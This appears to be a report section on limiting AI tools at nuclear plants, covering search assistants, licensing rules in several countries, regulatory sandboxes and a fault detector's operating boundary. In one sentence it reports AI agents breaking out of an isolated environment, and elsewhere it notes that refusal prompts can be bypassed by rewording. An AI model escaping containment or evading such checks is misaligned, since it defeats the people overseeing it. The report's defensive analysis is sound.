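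During the pilot, users needed an INPO login and special access, and the partner organisations kept control of their own data. These measures control who uses NIVA and which documents it can search, but they don't restrict what an authorised user may ask. NIVA also cites sources in its answers so that staff can check them. An oversight committee draws on eight organisations, but each plant still needs someone responsible for how its own staff use the answers.

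The Diablo Canyon plant in California had already installed another Atomic Canyon product, Neutron Enterprise. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that it runs on the plant's own computers without cloud access. Staff first used it to search only public NRC documents, and internal ones were to be added later. A vice-president of the licensee, PG&E, called the tool a "copilot" but not a "decision-maker". If it fails to find something, staff can still search the old databases. It can't alter the documents, so workers can check its summaries against them, but a summary may be wrong and a worker who relies on it alone could act on the error.

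### How a search tool starts giving operating advice

IEEE Spectrum describes the US assistants as reporting to humans and staying well away from plant operations. But an assistant with no connection to the controls can still affect operation through the person who reads its answers.

Suppose an engineer investigating a noisy feedwater pump asks the tool for past reports of similar vibration, then for a summary of what other plants did. The engineer next enters today's readings and asks which cause fits best, then asks whether the pump can run until the weekend. The first two requests are document searches, the third is for a diagnosis and the fourth is for operating advice. Nobody has changed the software, and every answer may come with citations. Even genuine citations can mislead, for example if the cited report concerns a different type of pump.

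An assistant's use can also drift into work that requires a qualified person. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of a digital adviser on radiation safety, which might recommend actions even though US regulatory guides imply that only certified professionals may perform certain tasks.

Some of the expansion is deliberate. In September 2025, Slider and Voelsing listed troubleshooting among the initial uses of the industry's planned language model, with AI helping to write plans for degraded equipment. Austin's schedule put the troubleshooting module in the second quarter of 2026, but its pilot had not begun by the August launch. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the module will suggest possible failure points, extending NIVA from finding documents to helping engineers diagnose equipment. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Atomic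 Canyon wants more contracts with individual plants. PG&E has said that its tool at Diablo Canyon could eventually play a larger role in maintenance, operations, design and engineering, according to Utility Dive. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a technology policy group, told The Markup that she did not trust that use would stop at one kind of task.

A separate troubleshooting module is still better than improvised diagnosis in a search tool. The restricted pilot lets licensees define a boundary for diagnosis and test it with their own engineers. They could also withdraw the module without losing document search. The boundary needs particular care if the assistant can read the plant's records, as Neutron can, because an answer that cites the noisy pump's maintenance history is easy to mistake for an engineering assessment of that pump.

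A reviewer can find improvised uses of the tool by reading the log of users' questions. If 1 percent of the questions are requests for operating advice, a reviewer who reads 300 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such request. The licensee can then stop the practice or assess it as a new function.

### Policy rules and access limits

A licensee can tell staff not to use an AI assistant for operating decisions, instruct the assistant to refuse questions about those decisions, or restrict what people and software can access.

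| Limit | What it can prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Misuse by staff who know the rule and have time to follow it | A hurried engineer, or a use that nobody thought to forbid |
| Instruction in the model's prompt | Many plainly worded requests for operating advice | The same request in different words |
| Access rights | Use without an account, and searches of closed records | A colleague who reads out the answer over the telephone |
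| Network separation | Commands from the tool to plant equipment | Advice that a person carries out |

An instruction in a prompt is only more text for the model to process, so nobody can guarantee that the model will follow it. If staff at each of the 94 reactors ask ten operating questions a week, and a model told to refuse such questions refuses 98 percent of them, it still answers about 19 a week across all of them. A new version of the model might follow the same instruction less reliably.

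Access rights and network separation hold whatever the model does, and engineers can check them by listing the accounts and connections and trying to get past them. According to Energiforsk, Nordic licensees allow AI servers only on company premises and let staff reach them only through the company's internal network. Security classes determine who may see which data. These rules protect information and also make unannounced updates harder, because the supplier can't reach the server over the public internet.

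Access limits can weaken when someone adds a connection. Austin's proposed architecture for NIVA includes the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to outside data and software. If a link lets an assistant file work orders as well as read maintenance records, the assistant can act as an agent rather than only a search tool. Tidy (2026) reported for the BBC, in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*, that AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated computer environment in 2026. A licensee should therefore give the assistant's account read-only permission and confirm after each new connection that an attempt to write fails.

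Access rights can't control what people do with an answer, so a written policy is still necessary. A specific rule works better than a general statement that AI doesn't make decisions. For example, the licensee could forbid staff from using an assistant's answer as grounds for keeping equipment in service. An auditor can check compliance by reading the justification in the work order.

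## How licences and regulations can make the limits binding

A licensee can change a limit in its own policy on an AI tool whenever it likes, but needs the regulator's approval to change one in the plant's licence. The regulator can also take enforcement action if the licensee breaches a licence limit. US and UK regulators apply their existing rules to AI, so a binding limit has to fit into an instrument designed for pumps, valves and conventional software.

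### Technical specifications and licence conditions in the United States

Every US power reactor licence includes technical specifications. The federal regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) sets out their parts. The last column shows how each part might include a limit on AI.

| Part | What it contains | Possible AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Values of process variables that protect the barriers against a release | None needed, because these apply whatever software the plant runs |
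| Safety system settings | Points at which automatic protection acts, chosen so that it acts before the plant reaches a safety limit | A trip setting that no AI tool can alter |
| Limiting conditions for operation | Lowest equipment capability or performance required for safe operation | The cap on a learned controller's output must be working |
| Surveillance requirements | Tests, calibrations and inspections | A periodic test of that cap |
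| Design features | Materials and layouts whose alteration would significantly affect safety | A one-way link out of the protection system |
| Administrative controls | Procedures, records, audits and reporting | Written approval of each model version |

If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut the reactor down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees. If the plant doesn't meet a limiting condition, the licensee must shut down or take the remedial action that the specifications allow.

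A limiting condition is compulsory only for four kinds of item: instruments that show in the control room that the cooling circuit has seriously deteriorated, conditions that the accident analysis assumes at the start, equipment that the plant relies on to limit an accident, and equipment that experience or risk analysis has shown to be significant for public safety. An AI leak detector might be an item of the first kind. The pump tool probably fits none of the four, since no accident analysis relies on it. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires limiting conditions for equipment classified as safety-related, which would also leave out the pump tool.

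The NRC may add any technical specification it finds appropriate, even one the criteria do not require. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance, Limitations, and Conditions of Licenses and Construction Permits* (2016) lets it attach other conditions to a licence. Such a condition might forbid any AI component from sending commands to the protection system.

A licence is poorly suited to details that change often. If it named the model version, every retrained model would need a licence amendment. If the supplier retrained the model every three months and an amendment took a year, four newer versions would exist by the time one was approved. The licence could instead restrict the licensee to versions on an approved list and specify the tests a version must pass to be added. US plants already handle some core limits similarly, keeping the numbers in a report separate from the licence.

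### Changes a licensee can approve itself

Most plant changes do not go to the NRC for approval. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a licensee make many of them itself under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The rule applies to the plant and procedures as described in the final safety analysis report, in which the licensee describes the plant and analyses possible accidents.

The licensee needs an amendment if the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four cover changes that more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either. The other four cover changes that introduce a new type of accident, introduce a malfunction with a new result, change a design limit for one of the barriers around the fuel, or depart from the analysis methods in the safety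 report.

Suppose the safety report assumes that a fault in the feedwater valve controller affects only one valve, but the new AI controller operates all four. A single bad output could then close every valve at once. The safety report did not evaluate that result, so under these criteria the licensee would need a licence amendment even if the new controller failed less often than the old one.

The frequency criterion can also require NRC approval for a well-protected controller. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC endorses, generally treats an increase of up to 10 percent in accident frequency as minimal. In the earlier example, a learned controller with a simple backup raised demands on the protection system by 30 percent, from 0.5 to 0.65 a year. If those demands come from events in the safety report, the licensee would need NRC approval before installing the controller.

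The pump tool would probably pass, because a notice to an engineer doesn't change how the pumps work. It might not pass if the licensee used the notices to justify dropping inspections that the safety report describes. An AI program that replaces a physics code in the accident analysis could meet the criterion on methods even if it isn't connected to the plant.

For each change it approves under the rule, the licensee must record why no amendment was necessary, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The regulator may therefore first learn of a change up to two years after the licensee made it. Inspectors can read the evaluations sooner, and an NRC manual chapter guides them through the steps, including how to judge a minimal increase. But they may have less time to do so, because NRC staff have recommended changes that could reduce direct inspection hours at US plants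 by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

Guidance on digital equipment supplies the detail that these rules lack. Regulatory guides describe methods that the NRC staff accept, though a licensee may propose and justify another. Regulatory Guide 1.187 covers the 50.59 process and endorses an industry appendix on digital changes. Some technical standards become binding when the NRC writes them into its regulations. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, a standard for the power, instrumentation and control parts of safety systems. An AI component inside such a system would have to meet the edition in force.

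### An illustrative clause

The hypothetical clause below follows the usual form of a US technical specification and applies to the learned controller that corrects the feedwater valves.

*Limiting condition:* The learned controller shall run only a model version on the approved list. A separate limiter shall keep the learned controller's corrections within 5 percentage points of the conventional controller's command. The conventional controller shall be ready to take over.

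*Applicability:* Mode 1 (operation at power), whenever the learned controller is in service.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. The limiter is not working | Switch to the conventional controller | 15 minutes |
| B. The installed model is not on the approved list | Switch to the conventional controller | 15 minutes |
| C. The conventional controller is not ready | Repair it, or put the valves under manual control | 1 hour |
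| D. Staff miss a deadline in A, B or C | Reduce power to Mode 2 | 6 hours |

| Periodic test | Interval |
|---|---|
| Compare the digital fingerprint of the installed model with the approved one | 24 hours |
| Replay stored inputs and compare the outputs | 31 days |
| Send corrections above 5 points and confirm that the limiter blocks them | 92 days |
| Transfer control to the conventional controller and confirm that the water level stays steady | 92 days |

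The clause contains only requirements that staff can check by observation or testing. It has no accuracy requirement, because a shift crew has no way of measuring accuracy. For each departure from the requirements, it specifies an action that staff can take without understanding the model.

To set the test intervals, analysts have to calculate how much of the time the controller would run without a working limiter and decide how much the plant can tolerate. If the limiter develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, and technicians test it every 92 days, a fault stays hidden for an average of 46 days, and the controller runs without a working limiter about 1.3 percent of the time. Testing every 31 days would reduce this to 0.4 percent.

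Whether the NRC would require such a clause depends on the accident analysis. If the analysis assumes that the learned controller can never move a valve by more than 5 points, it arguably depends on the cap as an operating restriction, which meets one of the four criteria. If it assumes that the controller can do anything to the valves, it does not depend on the cap, which is then only a convenience for the licensee. The licensee can therefore choose either to use the more pessimistic assumption or to have the controller regulated more tightly.

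### The 2024 review of US rules

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a research contractor, analysed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the report was published in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute started with the guides because they often contain more detail than the regulations. For each possible gap, the analysts considered whether someone could use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave reviewers enough help to evaluate that use. They then looked for related conflicts in the regulations.

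They found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. The largest was periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides are written on the assumption that people do the work. The other seven were manual actions in general, calculations made with AI, tests before a plant starts up, software for safety-related uses, control-room habitability, radiation safety work, and training and human factors.

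Most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must perform it, and most leave the choice of calculation method open. Exceptions include the regulations on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), which call for physics-based models. A neural network trained only on data could not replace those models under the present rules, however accurate it was.

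The NRC found its framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance might help in some areas. That finding addresses whether AI fits within the rules but leaves open what evidence will satisfy a reviewer, a difficulty NRC staff have acknowledged. An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) called the regulations fairly flexible, but said that verifying qualities such as explainability "gets a little more nuanced". Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, told an NRC workshop that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

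### What has followed in the United States

Dennis's working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all AI. Its least preferred options included new regulations, doing nothing, revising the guides one by one, and relying on industry AI standards. Muhlheim and colleagues had also favoured guidance over new rules because they thought it would avoid adding to regulatory uncertainty. The working group recommended that each technical area choose the form that suits it and start with near-term uses, such as online monitoring.

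Monitoring could also be the first use of AI to carry legal weight. US licensees must periodically test certain safety-related pumps and valves, and Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined how continuous monitoring, including machine learning, might meet that requirement. The licensee would then rely on the tool to comply with the law, so if the tool missed a fault, the licensee could also have failed to carry out a required test. An NRC report evaluates a machine-learning detector for the same purpose but sets no regulatory position.

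NRC staff have explored a graded approach to deciding how closely to examine such tools, based on four factors: the risk significance of the equipment; whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts the equipment's condition; what a failure could cause; and how well proven the technology is. The pump tool would score low on the first factor, but a similar tool on an emergency cooling pump would score high.

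The NRC has also rehearsed a review of an AI application. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application for a safety use of AI and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC's page on its preparations for AI, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists no AI-specific regulation or regulatory guide.

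According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The new term refers to the same technologies and does not imply that they have become more capable. Some pages still use the old term, so a thorough search for later documents has to include both.

A broader licensing reform could affect AI sooner than any AI guide. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two changes to 50.59. Licensees could use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase. They could also change some analysis methods without prior review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their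 models and quantifying uncertainty. Public comments closed on 31 August. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the final rule to reach the commission around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

Neither change is specific to AI, but both could affect its use. A risk calculation needs a failure probability for the AI component, and there is no accepted method for estimating one for a complex model. If analysts assume 1 failure in 1,000 demands and the true rate is 1 in 50, they underestimate the component's contribution to the risk by a factor of 20. The NRC says risk results would supplement the existing safety analysis rather than replace it, which limits the effect of such an error.

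The change on methods could let a licensee replace a slow physics code with a learned approximation, provided no other regulation requires a physics-based model. The NRC would then review the licensee's checking programme instead of each model. This is reasonable if the programme was designed for learned models, but one designed for physics codes might not include checks for gaps in training data.

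### The United Kingdom

UK law sets a goal and leaves the licensee to decide how to meet it. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the licensee must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The courts have interpreted this to mean that it must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but the law sets no ratio for this. Suppose an independent level sensor for a learned controller would cost £50,000 and prevent harm valued at £20,000. To reject the sensor, the licensee would have to argue that a cost of two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

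The nuclear site licence makes this general duty specific through 36 standard conditions. Under Condition 23, the licensee must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, use it to identify the necessary limits, called operating rules, and comply with them. If the safety case for a learned controller depends on a 5-point cap, the cap becomes an operating rule, and the licensee must obey it just as a US licensee must obey a technical specification.

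Condition 22 requires the licensee to have arrangements for controlling modifications and to classify each one by its importance to safety. ONR can require its own agreement before the more important ones go ahead. A retrained model would go through this process. Condition 27 requires suitable safety devices in good working order, which would apply to a limiter that the safety case relies on. Condition 28 requires regular examination, maintenance and testing.

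ONR (2024) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. How much explanation ONR expects depends on what the licensee claims for the tool. If conventional equipment already controls the risk, the licensee only has to show that an AI failure couldn't harm safety or security. For a critical function, ONR expects a much fuller explanation of how the system works. Suppliers may take on some oversight of a tool, but the licensee remains legally accountable. In April 2024, ONR knew of no AI performing a critical safety or security function in the UK's civil nuclear sector.

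Adelard has proposed that ONR also consider how easily people or monitors can detect a tool's failures. A tool with a minor effect on safety functions would count as low risk if its failures are obvious and medium risk if its wrong outputs look plausible. A language model that writes convincing summaries would therefore be rated a higher risk than a valve controller whose faults show up at once, even if both had the same minor effect on safety. Adelard also expects any licensee who claims that a tool has no effect on safety functions to give a concrete argument, so calling the tool "advisory" in the safety case would not be enough.

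### Canada, France and the EU

Canada combines a short licence with a longer licence conditions handbook, which explains how CNSC staff will check compliance. The licence requires the licensee to operate within the licensing basis, which includes the documents submitted with its application. A limit on an AI tool could be set in a document that forms part of that basis, and the licensee would need approval for any change that takes the plant outside the basis.

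French plants have general operating rules, which include technical specifications similar to those in the United States. Operators must declare less important modifications to the regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), and get its authorisation for more important ones. A substantial change to the installation needs a government decree. The main legal decision for an AI tool would therefore be which of these categories it belongs to.

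In France and other EU member states, the AI Act also places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. That category appears to cover such components in nuclear plants that supply electricity, although the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention nuclear plants.

Deciding which tools are safety components is harder. The Act's definition includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. According to an explanatory recital, safety components of critical infrastructure, such as systems for monitoring water pressure, protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. An AI monitor that warns of dangerous pressure would fit both descriptions. A learned feedwater controller fits the definition because its failure could endanger people,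 but it fits the recital badly if the plant can't run without it. There is a better argument for excluding the pump tool, which is a maintenance aid, particularly if technicians still check the pumps.

Suppliers' duties for high-risk tools include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For this part of the list, the supplier assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. A licensee that substantially modifies a high-risk tool, perhaps by retraining it, can become responsible for the supplier's duties. These requirements do not replace approval by the nuclear regulator.

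The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses on the list. A provisional agreement has no legal force, so a licensee has to take the date from the amended Act as published. The original Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A frozen model could stay outside the rules for years and then come under them after a major revision.

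### International guidance and standards

The IAEA's safety standards bind a licensee only when a country or its regulator adopts them. They already cover the operating limits, modifications and control systems that an AI tool might affect. The agency's 2025 publication on deploying AI offers advice but places no obligations on licensees. ONR reported in April 2024 that a separate IAEA document on the safety implications of AI was due late that year. It too was planned as a technical document, which does not set safety requirements.

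IEC standards can bind a licensee through national rules, its safety case or a contract. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. Both are written for a process in which developers write requirements, turn them into a design and check each stage, which doesn't fit the way training produces a model. In 2023 the IEC published TR 63468, a technical report on AI in nuclear control and electrical systems, but IEC technical reports contain information rather than requirements.

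Adelard considers current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing a tool. According to Dennis, the 2024 US review found that existing AI standards did not readily address the gaps in NRC guidance. A contract that requires only "compliance with AI standards" would therefore give a licensee little protection. A better contract would name the nuclear standard for the function's category, list the clauses a trained model can't meet, and state what evidence the supplier will provide instead.

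### Fixed rules or goals

The case for fixed rules is strongest in the control room, because a crew with 15 minutes to act shouldn't have to debate whether it is reasonable to keep using a tool. An inspector can also check a fixed rule without being an AI specialist, by comparing the installed model with the approved one, reading the log, or watching a technician test the limiter. Two inspectors will usually reach the same conclusion, and the licensee knows in advance what it will be.

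Open-ended goals can also encourage excessive caution. The NRC has made this argument in proposing to remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". According to Power Magazine, officials said the requirement had led to subjective expectations at very low doses. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that specific exposure limits would stay the same. In the UK, a government taskforce found that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, and that regulation had come to involve more process than the risks warranted. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026).

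The best argument for goals is that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI tool might go wrong. Suppose the pump tool runs the approved version, passes every periodic test and stays within its permitted conditions, but starts issuing far fewer notices. This could mean that the pumps are healthier or that the sensors have become less sensitive. The licensee hasn't broken any fixed rule, but a duty to reduce risk would require it to find out which explanation is right. A goal also still applies when technology changes, whereas a rule that requires a physics-based model excludes a learned one even if the learned one is later shown to be better.

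Under both the US and UK systems, the licensee has to prove its case when it applies for permission. After that, a US licensee that complies with its licence can generally carry on. If the NRC wants to impose a new requirement on an existing plant, it usually has to show under its backfitting rule that the added safety justifies the cost, though there are exceptions, including changes needed for adequate protection. A UK licensee's duty to reduce risk, by contrast, continues for as long as the plant runs. In a prosecution for failing in that duty, the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

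The UK system has an advantage for AI, where knowledge of failures is growing quickly. If researchers discover a new weakness in a type of model, a UK licensee using it has to consider what to do without waiting for ONR to write a rule. This depends on inspectors who can recognise a weak argument. They can ask for the test data, rerun a sample of cases and interview the engineers who act on the tool's advice. That takes far more time and expertise than checking a version number, and two competent inspectors may disagree about the result.

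Each country combines fixed rules with the licensee's judgement. A UK operating rule can be as exact as a US technical specification, and a US licensee must judge whether an increase in risk is minimal. For an AI tool, fixed rules could sensibly cover its authority, approved versions, output caps and fallback, because staff can check these during a shift. The licensee would justify the training data, the monitor's catch rate and the choice of permitted conditions in the safety case, and would have to revisit that justification whenever experience contradicted it.

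## Limits tried out with regulators, and one complete example

A licensee preparing a safety case for an AI tool often can't tell what evidence the regulator will accept, and the regulator may never have assessed a similar tool. A regulatory sandbox lets them work this out before anyone applies for approval. Regulators, licensees and developers choose a realistic use, write parts of a mock safety case for it, and look for claims that nobody could support. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, state that a sandbox is neither a shortcut through existing approval processes nor an endorsement of a product.

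### Four exercises with regulators

| Exercise | Participants | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| UK pilot, 2023 | ONR, the Environment Agency, licensees, universities, Adelard | Finding defects from plant inspection data; guiding a robot in a glove box |
| International pilot, 2024 | Canadian, UK and US regulators, IAEA, NEA, EPRI, licensees, AI suppliers | Planning plant maintenance autonomously; writing safety documents |
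| First RegLab cycle, 2025 | Regulators, licensees and technologists from seven countries | Finding anomalies in live plant data |
| UK project, 2025–26 | Four UK regulators, four nuclear companies, the University of York, TÜV SÜD | Reading weld radiographs; assessing and sorting radioactive waste from images |

The UK pilot produced the strictest limit. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, its participants did not think anyone could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised analysts to assume that the component fails by setting its failure probability to 1.

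With the AI's failure probability set to 1, the rest of the system has to keep people safe by itself. For the glove box, the participants proposed a new containment that could withstand any force the robot arm might exert during a fault. They also recommended locking the algorithm, monitoring the limits of its operating conditions, and having the system enter a safe state automatically so that staff have time to decide what to do.

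In the inspection case, the risk depended on the tool's authority. As an adviser, the tool could only recommend places to inspect, so if it missed a defect, inspectors might still find it on their usual rounds. In the role participants called "supervisor", the tool could also cancel inspections. If it missed a defect and cancelled the inspection there, nobody would look for it.

The 2024 pilot focused on how organisations make decisions when using AI and where people stay involved. Sefta and Smeatham name the pilot's two cases but report no limits that came out of them. The AI tools in both cases would work far from the reactor controls, but either could affect safety equipment through a skipped maintenance job or a wrong statement in a safety document.

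RegLab is the NEA's series of international sandboxes. It has four cycles planned between March 2025 and August 2027, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project*. For the first cycle, participants developed a hypothetical anomaly detector and examined it at workshops, including a two-day in-person meeting described in OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

The OECD NEA reports that they concluded explainability alone is not enough for uses with high safety consequences. They also wanted defence in depth, and justifications with numbers that an auditor can check. One reason is that a clear explanation can still lead to the wrong conclusion. A detector might correctly report that it flagged a pump because of a low flow reading, when the flow sensor had failed and the pump was healthy.

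Participants also suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on, according to Nuclear News. They wanted independent checks of the data and a record of its origin. When they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. For example, a physics model or a set of fixed rules could confirm the AI's output, or the AI could provide a secondary analysis alongside a conventional one.

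### The UK's two image-analysis uses

The 2025–26 project examined specific tools in more detail. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes frozen models that each do a single task. In the mock safety cases, participants had to support three claims: that the requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

In the weld case, a model sorts radiographs into cleared films and films with unacceptable defects. A radiographer reviews every flagged film but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 percent of the defects that need action, demonstrated with 95 percent confidence.

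If 2,000 radiographs include 40 such defects and the model only just meets the target, it clears four defective welds. A radiographer who rereads 5 percent of the cleared films has less than a one in five chance of seeing any of the four. Rereading the sample can help show whether the model is deteriorating over the years, but other barriers have to deal with the missed defects. The training and test sets contained only images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often the model would flag a sound weld.

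One of the waste models watches video of falling sludge and advises staff how far to fill a storage skip. Its provisional target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. If the model is right about each drop with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least two out of three right is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A model that is right 80 percent of the time would therefore succeed in about 90 percent of sets. To succeed in 95 percent of them, it would need to be right about 87 percent of the time. Before anyone could test the model against this target, a licensee would have to state how often a set may fail.

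Another model visually identifies particular waste items, and a conventional gamma detector then checks them. The manual process has produced no wrongly consigned waste, whereas the model currently detects about 80 percent of the items. The gamma detector can correct a wrong pick, but it can't find items the model misses if it checks only the ones the model picks.

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. It added that whether these uses can meet safety and environmental requirements depends on their detailed design and on where and how a licensee deploys them. The finding is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team would assess any real application. ONR also concluded that a goal-setting system accommodates AI better than a rules-based one, but the project did not assess the same case under both systems.

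The participants in all four exercises discussed their cases without seeking approval or running the tools in a plant. A sandbox can reveal that nobody knows how to support a claim, but it can't show that a tool satisfies the remaining claims. In the sludge case, the developers had not yet created the training data, so the regulators could consider only the concept. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years, told the organisers of the 2023 pilot to expect many applications to fail.

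### PRO-AID, a fault detector with published tests

To write a complete boundary, a licensee also needs test results for its tool. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has published some for PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults in pumps, heat exchangers and their sensors. According to Argonne, the program builds a physics model from the plant's piping diagram and a library of standard components. Engineers calibrate the model with plant records. PRO-AID then calculates the differences between the sensors' readings and the model, called residuals. Each fault disturbs some residuals and leaves others near zero, so the program can infer possible causes from the pattern.

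The program can also calculate values that the plant has no sensor to measure. For example, if two parallel pipes join, the flow in one is the total flow minus the flow in the other. *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues) calls this a virtual sensor and notes that it is valid only if the other sensors are correct and nothing leaks.

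They tested the method on the feedwater system of a pressurised water reactor, fitting the models to records from a start-up between 40 and 100 percent power. When they added 3°C to one temperature sensor's readings, the program identified that sensor. When they did the same to another sensor, it narrowed the cause to three possible sensors. They had first reset the residuals to remove the effect of an existing anomaly. This reset may have made the faults easier to detect.

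The program had found that anomaly in the real plant data just after the start-up. The pattern fitted either worse heat transfer in two feedwater heaters or an error in the total flow reading. Plant staff confirmed the abnormal behaviour, but the exact cause was not immediately clear. The feed pumps had too few sensors for Nguyen and colleagues to model them. Each drain pump had only one residual, so the program could detect a fault but couldn't tell whether it was in the pump or in a sensor.

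Another plant had enough sensors on a feedwater pump and its motor. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Feedwater Pump-Motor Set* reports that PRO-AID correctly diagnosed a 2 percent error in the flow sensor, a 2 percent error in the motor power sensor, and a rise in bearing friction, which it estimated had reduced efficiency by 1.6 percent. In *A physics-based parametric regression approach for feedwater pump system diagnosis*, researchers from Argonne and the utility Xcel Energy report that the method correctly diagnosed two real events, a pump fault and a gradual loss of performance, and that it still worked while the plant varied its power. These studies show that the method can detect small faults, but they include too few cases to show how often it would miss one.

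### An illustrative operating boundary

The boundary below is an invented example for a detector similar to PRO-AID. The plant has two constant-speed feedwater pumps, A and B. The detector reads flow, pressure and motor power, whereas the pump tool in earlier sections reads vibration and temperature. The sizes of the test faults come from the published tests. Most of the other values are assumptions that a licensee would have to replace with its own.

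Each day the detector makes three comparisons for each pump. It compares the two pumps' combined flow with the total feedwater flow, and expresses the difference as a percentage of one pump's flow. It also compares the pump's pressure rise and motor power with the values a healthy pump would have at the measured flow. Suppose the fitted curves are

$$H = 1.25 - 0.25q^2, \qquad P = 0.5 + 0.5q$$

where $q$ is the flow, $H$ the pressure rise and $P$ the motor power, each as a fraction of its value at full power. If the flow sensor reads 2 percent high at full power, the expected pressure rise falls by 1 percent and the expected motor power rises by 1 percent. The detector treats a comparison as disturbed when its daily average is off by more than 0.5 percent on two days in a row.

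| Fault | Flow disturbed | Pressure disturbed | Power disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A's flow sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total-flow sensor | Yes | No | No |
| One of pump A's pressure sensors | No | Yes | No |
| Pump A's motor power sensor | No | No | Yes |
| More friction in pump A's bearings | No | No | Yes |
| Worn impeller (the wheel that drives the water) in pump A | No | Yes | Yes |

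A power sensor fault and extra bearing friction produce the same pattern, so the detector has to list both. The complete boundary might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Finds faults that develop over a week or more in the two pumps, their motors and the listed sensors. Existing alarms and trips stay in service, and no safety function relies on the detector |
| Authority | Sends notices to a maintenance engineer. "No fault found" may support postponing a pump overhaul by up to six months if handheld vibration readings agree. Nobody may use a result to change an operating limit or a safety-system test |
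| Users | Maintenance engineers who have completed training on the detector within the past two years |
| Inputs | One reading a minute of total feedwater flow and of each pump's flow, inlet pressure, outlet pressure and motor power, through a one-way link |
| Plant conditions | Mode 1, at 90–100% power and steady to within 1% for 30 minutes; both pumps running; feedwater within 5°C of its normal temperature |
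| Outputs | "No fault found", "cannot judge", or "possible fault" with the three comparisons and every cause that fits. Lists all the flow sensors if only the flow comparison is disturbed, by less than 1.5% |
| Monitors | Show "cannot judge" if less than 12 hours of the day meets the plant conditions, more than 10% of readings are missing, a sensor's scatter falls below a tenth of normal, or the pattern fits no listed fault. Also show it if staff confirm a sensor fault or rule out every listed cause |
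| Fallback | After three days of "cannot judge", technicians take handheld vibration and flow readings every week. After 90 days, overhauls return to their fixed schedule |
| Periodic test | Every month, engineers replay stored inputs and expect identical outputs. They also add a 2% error to each flow and power sensor in turn, and a 1.6% rise in motor power, to copies of recent data. The detector must list the right cause each time |
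| Changes | Parameters stay fixed within a numbered version. After refitting the model or overhauling a pump, engineers repeat all tests and run the detector silently for three months |
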